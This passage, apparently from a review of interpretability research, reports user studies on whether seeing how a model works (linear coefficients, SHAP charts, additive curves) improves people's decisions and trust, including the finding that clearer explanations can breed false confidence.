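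| Source of the chart | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression, a linear model | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression, a linear model | 54.2% |
| SHAP, a method for explaining any model | 61.6% |

The random charts contained no information, so Dinu and colleagues suggest that people who saw them simply chose the model with the lower displayed error, which was sometimes the right answer. The charts from the two linear models, which many researchers consider interpretable by nature, were no more useful overall than random numbers.

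In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to forecast bicycle rentals with the help of a model that adds up one curve for each input. About half of them saw the curves. Among those who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% chose it when they had seen the curves and 60.2% when they had not. The average errors were 108.8 bicycles with the curves and 115.9 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a small benefit is still possible, because Bohlen and colleagues estimate that detecting effects this small would take about 1,300 to 2,000 participants. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

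Clear explanations can also give people false confidence. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested explanations that exactly matched decision trees and logistic regressions. People drew unsupported conclusions more often from the explanations they understood better. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) studied systems that turn questions into database queries. People who saw less of a system's workings were more cautious about accepting its answers.

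These experiments count against the idea that people make better decisions simply because they can see how a model works. None of them tested wavelet features, whose names mean less to most people than "number of bathrooms". But most of the participants were laypeople with a few minutes to learn about a model, and specialists can use the same information differently. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the three-bathroom apartments because they could see from the bathroom coefficient that the model would overprice them.
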